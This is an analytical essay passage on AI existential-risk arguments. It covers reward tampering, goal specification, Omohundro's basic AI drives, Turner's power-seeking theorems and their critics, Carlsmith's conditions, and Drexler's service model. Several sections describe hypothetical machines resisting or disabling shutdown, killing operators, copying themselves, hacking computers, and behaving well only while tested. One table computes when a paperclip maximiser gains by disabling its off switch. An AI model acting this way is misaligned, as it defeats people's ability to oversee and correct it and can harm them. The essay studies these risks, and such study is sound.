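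A machine that only watches a fake number could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau examine what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeker's best strategy is the same as that of an agent that only wants to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and all it can do is keep that reward from being taken away. For the agent with a specific goal, they suggest that finding a safe place to use the box might involve hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

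They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems, and Hibbard remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are not complete proofs. Hutter guessed in 2012 that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, which he compared to taking drugs, because an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run. But the risk of early death is only a reason to tamper carefully, and it wouldn't deter an agent that could secure both its reward signal and its own survival. Hutter also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher as a possibility.

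Ten years later he co-wrote *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which predicts tampering. The paper considers an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards people send it. If people send a large reward whenever they are pleased with the state of the world, the agent's goal could be either the state that pleased them or the sending of the reward. Both explanations fit every reward the agent has ever received, and no observation can refute the second, so the agent has an incentive to intervene in how it gets its rewards. The argument depends on "a few assumptions", according to the published abstract. The paper also discusses several ways of avoiding the problem, such as having the agent imitate people, and raises concerns about them.

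These arguments apply to agents that pursue reward, which may not include every system trained with rewards. For agents that do, AIXI shows that a general intelligence with a simple goal is possible, but the goal is to maximize reward rather than paperclips, as in the famous example. AIXI would make paperclips only as long as that was the best way to increase its reward.

### How simple is "make paperclips"?

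The goal of making paperclips is two words long in English, but the length of a description depends on the language. The standard reply is that the choice of language makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. A program written in one programming language can always run in another if you add a translator, so switching languages adds at most the translator's length. Legg and Hutter expect that length to be small for any reasonable choice of language.

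The reply works well for long descriptions but not for short ones. A 1,000-bit translator hardly matters when the description is ten million bits long, but it is far longer than a 20-bit description. Someone could even invent a language in which a single symbol means "make as many paperclips as possible". Anyone who calls a goal simple therefore has to specify which language the machine uses to express it.

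At one extreme, the machine has no world model and the goal must define a paperclip in physical terms. The definition might start with a piece of steel wire bent into loops that grip sheets of paper. It would then have to define steel, wire, gripping and paper, and specify whether plastic clips, rusty clips and clips a hundred metres long count. A single page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and it would still be full of English words the machine couldn't interpret. A full definition in terms of particles would presumably be much longer.

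At the other extreme, the machine has already learned a world model that contains a million concepts, including paperclips. Its designers could number the concepts and give it the number for paperclips. This takes about 20 bits, since log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, plus a few more for "maximise the number of". That is over a thousand times shorter than a one-page definition of the same intended goal.

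The information is now in the world model, which the machine needs anyway in order to plan, so the goal adds very little. By this measure, general intelligence makes simple goals easier to have. It does the same for goals that are much harder to define from scratch, because any other concept on the list would also take 20 bits to specify.

The figure of 20 bits assumes that the model contains a separate, well-labelled concept of a paperclip. A model that a machine learned for itself might instead contain a slightly different concept, such as "things that people call paperclips" or "things that look like paperclips to a camera". These concepts would cover the same objects in nearly every ordinary case, but they would differ when a powerful machine looked for the easiest way to get more of them. Choosing between them might take only a few more bits, but somebody would have to know that there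 was a choice to make.

### Diamonds and changing models

Paperclips are a slightly awkward example because their definition is vague. The diamond maximiser, a hypothetical machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, avoids this problem. Diamond consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, so it has a short and fairly exact chemical definition. If it is hard to give a machine even this goal, vagueness can't be the only obstacle.

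Giving AIXI the goal of making diamonds is hard, even with unlimited computing power. The programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses only have to produce the right observations and rewards. One program might simulate atoms, another might simulate quantum fields, and a third might use a theory that no human has thought of. Nothing in any of them is labelled "carbon", so to reward diamonds instead of pictures of diamonds, the designers would need a rule for finding the diamonds in every program that might turn out to describe the world correctly.

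One solution, which Hibbard recommends, is to define the goal in terms of the agent's world model. As in Petersen's design, the agent then has no reason to fool itself with photographs. But the model has to be right. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He thinks that agents with inaccurate models have much simpler problems than tampering with their rewards.

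An agent that improves its model faces a different problem, which is that its old goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. It can occur when an agent replaces its ontology, the set of things and states in its model. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined, its new model may not include atoms at all. The agent can't make plans until it has decided what its goal now means.

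AIXI never has this problem, because its rewards are inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it believes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because people who build machines usually care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. The agent can score a state of its new model by using a map, φ (phi), to translate it into a state of the old model, then applying its original utility function, U. The map can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another. To find a good map, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let the agent use either model to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible.

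De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five places. His program ran ten searches for a translation, each from a random starting point. The best result matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one. It also matched the places next to the ends, and the new middle place corresponded about equally to each of the two old middle places. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

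This is an easy case, however, because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor. Its goal could have been defined by its inputs from the start. If its goal had instead been to stand in the second place from the left, which looks the same as its neighbour, De Blanc's translation would give a score of 1 to the second place in the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the original goal does not imply it. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. He suggests studying how people cope with their own ontological crises.

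### Does the goal itself require general intelligence?

A system needs almost no intelligence to have a goal about a sensor reading. A thermostat has such a goal, at least in a minimal sense, and AIXI shows that the most general agent imaginable could have one too.

A goal about real paperclips requires a world model that includes paperclips, but the model can be narrow. A factory robot can plan to make more clips if it keeps track of wire, cutting tools and finished clips. It doesn't need to model banks, elections or quantum mechanics, and it will probably never encounter a borderline case of a paperclip.

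General intelligence becomes important if the goal has to keep its meaning outside the factory. A machine that could redesign matter would have to decide whether to count microscopic paperclips, simulated ones, or clips in a universe with no paper. It would need broad knowledge even to describe these possibilities, but it couldn't work out from knowledge alone which of them to count. Someone who wanted it to keep making ordinary paperclips would need a far better translation method than de Blanc's.

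A machine therefore does not need general intelligence to have a simple goal, though it may need it to apply that goal in unfamiliar situations. Critics who say that a general intelligence could not have such a simple goal must explain what would stop a very large world model from working with a 20-bit pointer. The best explanation so far is that the pointer might stop working when the model changes. That is a real difficulty for anyone who wants a machine to pursue one particular goal, but it gives no reason to expect the goal to become richer or kinder, since the machine might just as easily end up maximising something slightly different from paperclips.

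## How can a simple goal lead to dangerous behaviour?

Making paperclips is harmless in itself, so any danger has to come from the steps a capable machine would take to make more of them. Some of those steps would help with almost any goal. A machine can usually achieve more if it is not switched off, and if it has more money, materials or computing power. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals like these. If it is true, people can predict something about a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

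### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea before Bostrom gave it its current name. Omohundro (2008) began his paper on the "basic AI drives" by arguing that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful.

He has told the story several times since. The robot's only goal is to win at chess. In one version, on a slide in Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011), it has a one-line utility function, which is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. Beating a grandmaster therefore counts for more than beating a beginner, and nothing else counts.

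Omohundro (2012), in *The Future of Computing*, describes a robot built to win at chess. It plays and studies the games of the masters, as its designers hoped. When someone decides to unplug it, the robot tries to prevent this because it couldn't win any more games if unplugged, although nobody programmed it to protect itself. If the person keeps trying, the robot has a reason to kill them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that nothing in the robot's utility function counts against murder. The robot would also have reason to store copies of itself in different places, so that an accident in one of them wouldn't stop it from playing.

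Omohundro argues that a machine with the goal of playing chess would resist if its owners also wanted it to play checkers, because that would take time away from chess. When it learned about the internet, it would break into other computers to run its chess programs on them. It might rob a bank to pay for chess books and tutors. If it could read its own source code, it would study computer science and compiler design to make its algorithms faster, and then start designing better hardware for itself. Omohundro concludes that it would behave like a "human sociopath fixated on chess", and that the argument does not depend on the goal being chess.

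One argument for self-protection is that a robot with the goal of playing chess would resist being unplugged, because it couldn't play once it was off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complains that very smart people still reject this argument, although his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to his friends. The logic is simple, but it assumes that the robot knows about the plug and has enough chess left to play to make resistance worthwhile.

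### What is useful for almost any goal?

Bostrom's version of the argument is more guarded. He gives similar reasons for expecting several instrumental goals to be widespread, but he also describes circumstances in which an agent would not have them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say people have a drive to file a tax return, for example, even though most have good instrumental reasons to do it.

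An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can often help achieve the goal by continuing to exist. It doesn't need to fear death or value its own life. For software that can copy itself, the survival of one machine may not matter much, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

Better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about, so an agent has an incentive to improve its own cognition. But thinking uses resources, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need to reason well itself. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects the incentive to be strongest for an agent that has a fairly unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

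A paperclip maker that finds better technology for bending wire gets more paperclips from the same steel. But it has to pay for the research and learn to use the new process, so an improvement isn't always worth having.

Matter, energy, space and time are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources, because sufficiently advanced technology would make it very easy to get more. A machine that could build one self-copying space probe could colonise much of the observable universe with little effort beyond building that probe. Even if its goal concerned only its home planet, it could use the extra material to defend the planet and to build computers to calculate how best to run it.

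Putting a limit on the goal may not help either. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking the count and gather more resources for further checks. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine will continue unless checking carries a penalty or some other action has higher expected utility. A small penalty for using resources would eventually stop it, but a limited goal doesn't by itself guarantee limited activity.

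Agents that lack the technology to expand easily, or that have equally powerful rivals, may not benefit from expanding. Bostrom also warns that these instrumental goals are easier to predict than the actions a superintelligence would take to achieve them. In some situations, the best action might even be to help people. A machine whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi could cooperate with humans while this produced the most digits and turn on them once it expected to calculate more without them, so its cooperation would be poor evidence that it was safe.

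### Simple goals and complicated plans

The robot's goal fits in one line, but its plans involve compilers, bank security and the habits of the person who can unplug it. The plans are complicated because the world is complicated. Chess is a smaller example. Checkmate can be explained in a few sentences, but people have written many books about how to achieve it.

A machine with a simple goal may still behave in complex ways and pursue things its goal doesn't mention. According to Arbital, a paperclip maximiser would do science without being curious, because if a critic can see that research would lead to more paperclips, so can the machine. It could also pretend to be nice if that would lead to more paperclips.

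This reasoning works best when the benefits of research are foreseeable. Often they aren't, and curious people make useful discoveries through research that nobody could have justified in advance. But a machine that knew this would have an instrumental reason to spend some time exploring things that looked useless. It would behave much like a curious agent, except that it would stop exploring if exploration no longer seemed likely to help it achieve its goal.

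### When is it worth disabling the switch?

A small calculation shows what the argument about self-preservation depends on. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for 100 days, and every night there is a 1% chance that its operators switch it off for good. It is certain to be running on the first day, has a 99% chance of running on the second, a 0.99² chance on the third, and so on. The number of paperclips it can expect to make is

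10 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 634.

Now suppose that the machine can disable the switch before it starts, but would lose 50 paperclips by doing so. It would then make 1,000 and end up with 950. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will disable the switch, although switches and operators are not part of that goal.

Small changes to the case reverse the decision:

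| Machine | Expected value if it leaves the switch alone | Expected value if it disables the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-day job | 634 | 950 | Disables it |
| 5-day job | 49 | 0 | Leaves it alone |
| 100-day job, with no switch in its world model | 1,000 (by its own estimate) | 950 | Leaves it alone |
| 100-day job, with a value of 400 on leaving operators in control | 1,034 | 950 | Leaves it alone |

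On the 5-day job, the machine could make at most 50 paperclips, and it would lose all of them by disabling the switch. With these numbers, disabling the switch raises the expected number of paperclips only if the job lasts at least 34 days. A machine that valued later paperclips much less than earlier ones would also have less reason to disable the switch, even on a long job.

The machine with no switch in its world model has the same goal and the same job as the first one. It leaves the switch alone because its model predicts no gain from spending 50 paperclips on disabling it. Ordinary chess programs are in this position, since they represent a board and its pieces but not the plug. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from the previous year, describes what systems would do once they were "sufficiently powerful", and its reasoning requires them to have some ability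 to predict the effects of their actions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post, instead takes Omohundro to be making a claim about "AIs of the kind we already have". That claim would be wrong about ordinary chess programs.

A machine with a simple goal can be dangerous, depending on how far into the future that goal extends and what the machine's world model includes. The machine's other values matter mainly because they could remove the danger.

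### Could added values remove the danger?

In the last row of the table, the machine also values leaving its operators free to switch it off. If this is worth more to it than 316 paperclips, the difference between 950 and 634, it will leave the switch alone. Over a longer job of 1,000 days, the machine could expect about 1,000 paperclips if it left the switch alone and 9,950 if it disabled the switch, so it would have to value its operators' freedom to switch it off at more than about 8,950 paperclips.

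The wording of the added value also matters. Suppose the machine got its 400 points only when the operators switched it off. On the last day of the job, it could gain at most 10 points by working, but 400 by annoying its operators until they switched it off. It would then have a reason to provoke shutdown, which is a different problem from resisting it.

Omohundro's remedy is to give machines additional values from the beginning, because they would resist having them added later. He recognises that this is difficult. Suppose the chess robot discovers that it can get money by robbing people at cash machines. If its designers make it feel revulsion within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people from just outside that distance. If they teach it that stealing money is wrong, it might steal something else. If they forbid it to take things by force, it could hire someone to do it. Each rule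 blocks only one plan, and the goal of winning at chess still gives the robot a reason to look for another. Omohundro therefore wants the robot to have compassionate and altruistic values, so that it cares how its actions affect others.

He suggests "AI scaffolding" as a temporary measure. The first systems would place a low value on using resources outside a fixed pool and a high value on shutting down gracefully in specified circumstances. They would also need human approval before modifying themselves. People would then use these weaker but safer systems to help design less restricted ones. The approach depends on getting the early values right, but those values could be much simpler than the full range of human values.

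### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

The chess robot and the paperclip machine have known goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues wanted a result that covered most goals. They studied Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. The model has a finite number of states, and each action takes the agent from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible. The discount rate γ (gamma) determines how much later rewards count, and when γ is close to 1, the agent is very patient.

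Suppose an agent has to choose one state to stay in permanently: switched off, in room A or in room B. The three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six possible assignments. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms has it in the other four. Under most of these reward functions, the agent therefore gets the highest reward by staying on, because there are two ways to stay on and only one way to be off. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, being off would have the highest reward in only 1 assignment in 100.

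Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states in different ways. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second, provided that the states after each action can't be reached by any other route. "Most reward functions" refers to this count, not to all reward functions or most of the ones that engineers are likely to use.

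They also define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here, R(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, and V*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from that state. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't change its current state. It then averages the result over a range of reward functions (the E) and rescales it so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and need not involve power over anyone else.

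The theorem about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state forever, and shutdown is a state they can never leave. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the computer game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. They keep the rules of movement but vary the reward function, and most of the possible functions look nothing like the game's usual score. In their example, going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of possible futures open, so under most reward functions the agent does better by not going left.

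The result isn't true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is still better for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the more powerful state is a detour.

Turner and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's policy is optimal, that the environment is finite and that the agent can see the environment's full state. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The researchers conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they have no formal account of when power-seeking would disempower anyone. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power.

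Later work relaxes the assumption that agents act optimally. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli found a similar tendency in 2022 among a broad class of decision-makers that people can redirect from one goal to another. The same paper notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these theorems to them.

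### What do the critics dispute?

Thorstad objects that arguments for instrumental convergence often move between three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

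This is a good objection to the claim that intelligent agents in general would seize power. It does much less to show that a machine with only one simple goal would be safe, because Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing the bank, and such a machine has no other values. The disagreement is then about whether people are likely to build one.

He also thinks that the theorem about shutdown supports the wrong step in the argument. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help to explain why people couldn't turn off a machine that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying to do so. One possible reply is that people who can switch a machine off threaten its goal, so it has a reason to take that ability away from them. Omohundro's robot reasons this way about the person with the plug. But disabling one switch is far less drastic than disempowering everyone, and the theorem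 does not show that a machine would have to go that far.

Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either this solves the problem, because engineers can lure dangerous agents into Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. But if agents group states together like that, we also can't learn much about whether they would avoid shutdown by counting states.

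A paperclip maximiser would not go to Dreamland, however large it was, because there are no paperclips there. It would avoid an early shutdown for the same reason. The thought experiment therefore weakens the theorem as a guide to machines whose goals are unknown, but it does not affect the calculation about the switch, which does not involve counting reward functions.

Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If he adds blackmail and murder as options, many more rearrangements favour crime, yet he is no more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, a machine that has learned reasonable values from reasonable training didn't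 avoid all the bad rearrangements by luck.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorem cannot show how hard it is, because it does not model how training produces goals.

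According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow agrees in "Instrumental Divergence" that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close some options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Preferring to keep options available is also different from preferring to make them as secure as possible. For example, a machine might avoid burning down a library without posting armed guards outside it. Gallow finds that few instrumental goals are convergent under three constraints on what one may assume about an agent's desires. Predicting dangerous power-seeking would require assuming more about what the machine wants. The chess robot example does so by specifying the robot's goal completely, but an argument about unknown future machines does not.

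In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks it may not be much use for prediction. One reason is that it isn't always possible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For instance, a steel mill would be more useful to a paperclip maximiser and an observatory to a machine that wanted to map the stars, so neither is simply the more powerful choice. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A machine that could take control of both the mill and the observatory would not have to choose, and either goal could give it a reason to take both.

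## What does general intelligence add to the danger?

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and the virus behind it had no intelligence at all. A machine clearly doesn't need general intelligence to do harm on a huge scale, so the case for AI risk has to explain what general intelligence adds. It helps to compare four things that have equally simple goals but very different abilities. (A virus has a goal only in the thin sense that it reliably produces more viruses.)

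| | What it tends to produce | What happens when people get in its way | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Copies of itself | Nothing, unless a chance mutation gets past the obstacle | It needs hosts and can't foresee a vaccine |
| Computer worm | Copies of itself on other computers | It keeps trying the methods its author gave it | People can repair the flaw it exploits |
| AlphaZero | Won games | It finds another move | It can only make moves, and its model covers only the board |
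| General agent told to win at chess | Won games | It looks for another plan, on or off the board | Rivals, scarce resources, its own mistakes and the skills it lacks |

AlphaZero is far more intelligent than a virus but far less dangerous. Müller and Cannon ask whether such programs are harmless because they aren't intelligent enough or because their intelligence is too specialised. Specialisation is the better explanation. A chess program has no information even about what the pieces look like. With more computing power, AlphaZero would find better moves, but it would still compare only moves.

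A general agent with the same goal could act outside the game to achieve it, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Drexler (2019) recalls in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made the same point in a conversation around 1990, using the example of a chess player that turns every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery.

The exact goal still matters. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. "Win this game" is as simple as "win as many games as possible", but it gives a generally intelligent agent much less reason to do anything drastic.

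The four also differ in how they respond to opposition. The smallpox virus couldn't notice the vaccination campaign that eradicated it, let alone sabotage it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, bases his argument on this kind of difference. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown does passive damage, because nuclear contamination doesn't try to avoid clean-up. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison, he says, but they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. A capable agent that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how other failures could reach an existential scale before people noticed and corrected them.

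General intelligence therefore adds less to the amount of harm than to the difficulty of stopping it.

### Which abilities does the danger need?

"General intelligence" bundles together several abilities that a machine could have separately. Suppose that a machine running a factory wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and its owners want to turn it off. At least five abilities would help it:

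- a model of the world that includes itself and the people who can stop it
- planning over long periods
- skill in many domains
- finding a new route when someone blocks the old one
- influence over people

To resist its owners deliberately, the machine would need a world model that included them. Otherwise it would have no reason to resist, like the machine with no off switch in its model. The model could leave out most facts about the owners, but it would have to include their ability to cut the power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related precondition, that some AI systems will have situational awareness, meaning they will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A factory machine with this knowledge could behave well while its owners were testing it and resist them only after the tests were over.

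Waiting requires the machine to plan ahead, but how far ahead depends on the obstacle. Copying itself to another computer might take minutes, while buying up the world's steel would take years. Even a machine able to make long plans would have no reason to make them if its goal covered only today's production.

A machine would need far more skills to do without humanity than to escape from one company. If it were an expert hacker and hopeless at everything else, it might still copy itself to thousands of computers. But it would then depend on people to repair those computers and supply them with electricity, so it would have a reason to keep people alive and at work.

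If the machine had only one plan, its owners could contain it fairly easily by changing a password or locking a door, much as they would repair the flaw that a worm exploits. If it responded to every obstacle with a new plan, they would have to anticipate all its plans in advance. AlphaZero already makes new plans with superhuman skill when its opponents block the old ones, but it is harmless because all its alternatives are moves on the board. This ability becomes dangerous when the machine's world model includes routes through other people's computers, money and power supplies.

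Influence over people would be useful to a machine because people can do physical work, open locked doors and spend money. A machine that could persuade or pay a technician to do a job wouldn't need a robot. It might not need the technician either if it could take control of enough equipment by hacking.

Hacking, persuasion and money can replace one another to some extent. It is much harder to see what could replace a model of the world that includes the machine's opponents, or the ability to find a way around them. Neither obviously involves the machine asking whether paperclips are worth making, although Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to consider things outside a chess game should also be able to reflect on its goals.

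### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replaces general intelligence with three narrower conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
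- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

He doesn't think advanced capability requires human-level AI or superintelligence. The system has to be very good at some set of powerful tasks, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence has to be very good at virtually everything. A system with advanced capability may also consist of many smaller systems that interact.

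A virus and an ordinary worm meet none of the conditions. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as an agentic planner, but not a thermostat or a forest fire, however reliably the fire spreads. He says AlphaGo, a related program, lacks strategic awareness because its models are limited to the Go board. AlphaZero's models are limited in the same way. A general chess agent would have strategic awareness if it could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and used that prediction in its plans. A chatbot that could make that prediction but never used it to plan would not qualify.

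A system could meet all three conditions without being much of a threat. Carlsmith chose to include weaker systems because he has never heard a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger. In 2021, he estimated a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, but only about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then. Together, these figures imply that if the systems were feasible, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 13. The rest of his argument concerns whether people would build and deploy such systems, and whether their objectives would go badly wrong. (By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.)

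Carlsmith's conditions make the three claims in the puzzle easier to reconcile. The claims seemed to conflict because danger seemed to require general ability, and general ability seemed to bring richer values. If a machine can be dangerous because it plans, understands power and excels at hacking, a critic has to show that these particular abilities bring richer values. Strategic awareness does involve a kind of self-knowledge, but a machine can work out what would happen if it were turned off without considering whether its goal is a good one.

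A critic could reply that a machine can't predict how people will react without knowing what they value. That is probably true of any machine good at persuasion, so such a machine would know that people prefer being alive to having more paperclips. But the critic would still have to explain why knowing this would change the machine's goal.

Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require the machine's goal to be simple. He defines agentic planning without assuming that a system's objectives are simple or long-term, or that it maximises expected utility. The paperclip maximiser is one example of what he worries about, but a machine with dozens of conflicting goals could be another.

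### General ability without a general agent

Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes that a society could have general AI capability without building any generally intelligent agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, the capability comes from a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. Some of them develop new systems, so the collection can keep expanding to cover new tasks. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", but without implying that the result is an agent.

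Suppose a city wants a new bridge. One service turns the request into a specification, and several others propose designs. Another looks for faults in the designs and is finished when it delivers its list. Human engineers then choose a design. Together, the services might contain more knowledge about bridges than any living engineer has, but none of them has the goal of filling the world with bridges.

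Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to support this proposal. If intelligence can go with more or less any goal, a very intelligent system can have a goal limited in scope and duration. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives. Acquiring resources or protecting itself for the future would be a waste of effort, no matter how intelligent it was.

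An excellent version of Drexler's translator would draw on chemistry, history and psychology, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. The example shows that a rich world model isn't dangerous by itself. It also fits with dividing general intelligence into separate abilities, because the translator has broad knowledge but no reason to make long plans or look for ways to bypass people.

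On this model, the puzzle doesn't arise in its usual form because the collection of services has general ability but no single goal, and each service has a goal but does only a limited job. The danger would return if someone built one agent with both general ability and an open-ended goal. Drexler acknowledges that advanced services could make such agents easier to build and could also help people with bad intentions. He hopes few people would have a good reason to build such agents, since the services would already provide the same benefits.

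Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler compared his model with what had happened since. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single large language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his model fitted reality quite well, because people were adapting general systems to particular tasks. But he concluded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable.

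This considerably weakens the model as a forecast, but its design is still a good reply to anyone who thinks general capability must come with a general agent. The design's safety depends on keeping tasks limited and preventing the services from working together against their users. Drexler thinks developers can readily avoid such collusion. He expects collusion to be easiest among a few similar systems with shared objectives, especially when a plan can succeed without every system's cooperation, and harder among more numerous and diverse systems.

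### Does power come from individual intelligence?

People often introduce AI risk by saying that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. Grace thinks this gives individual intelligence too much credit. She imagines a Stone Age genius who might need a whole day to fetch water, and a present-day American of average ability who can buy drinks from the other side of the world. The American benefits from knowledge that other people accumulated, and from the banks and communications that help them work together. Grace adds that even today, geniuses live much like people of average intelligence.

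If she is right, a machine slightly more intelligent than any person wouldn't suddenly have its own advanced technology. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine's power would also depend on what people allowed it to do. If its owners kept everything it earned, even brilliant work might not make it more powerful.

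Carlsmith accepts some of this, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that a human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But AI systems can also form groups and use technology. Human organisations are limited by their members' abilities, and human values guide them in important ways. A company made up entirely of machines might have neither restraint.

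Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of her essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, suggests that one reason is that AI systems can share their weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. The commenter compares this to everyone on the Manhattan Project having von Neumann's knowledge and skills. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, since the project also needed uranium and factories, and identical copies would share the same blind spots. But people have no comparable way to pass on what they know.

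Grace's objection is strong against the idea that one slightly superhuman machine would quickly take over the world. It is much weaker when applied to thousands of machines that can copy what they learn and talk to one another. It also suggests that people could reduce the danger by limiting machines' access to money, computers and each other, without making them less intelligent.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

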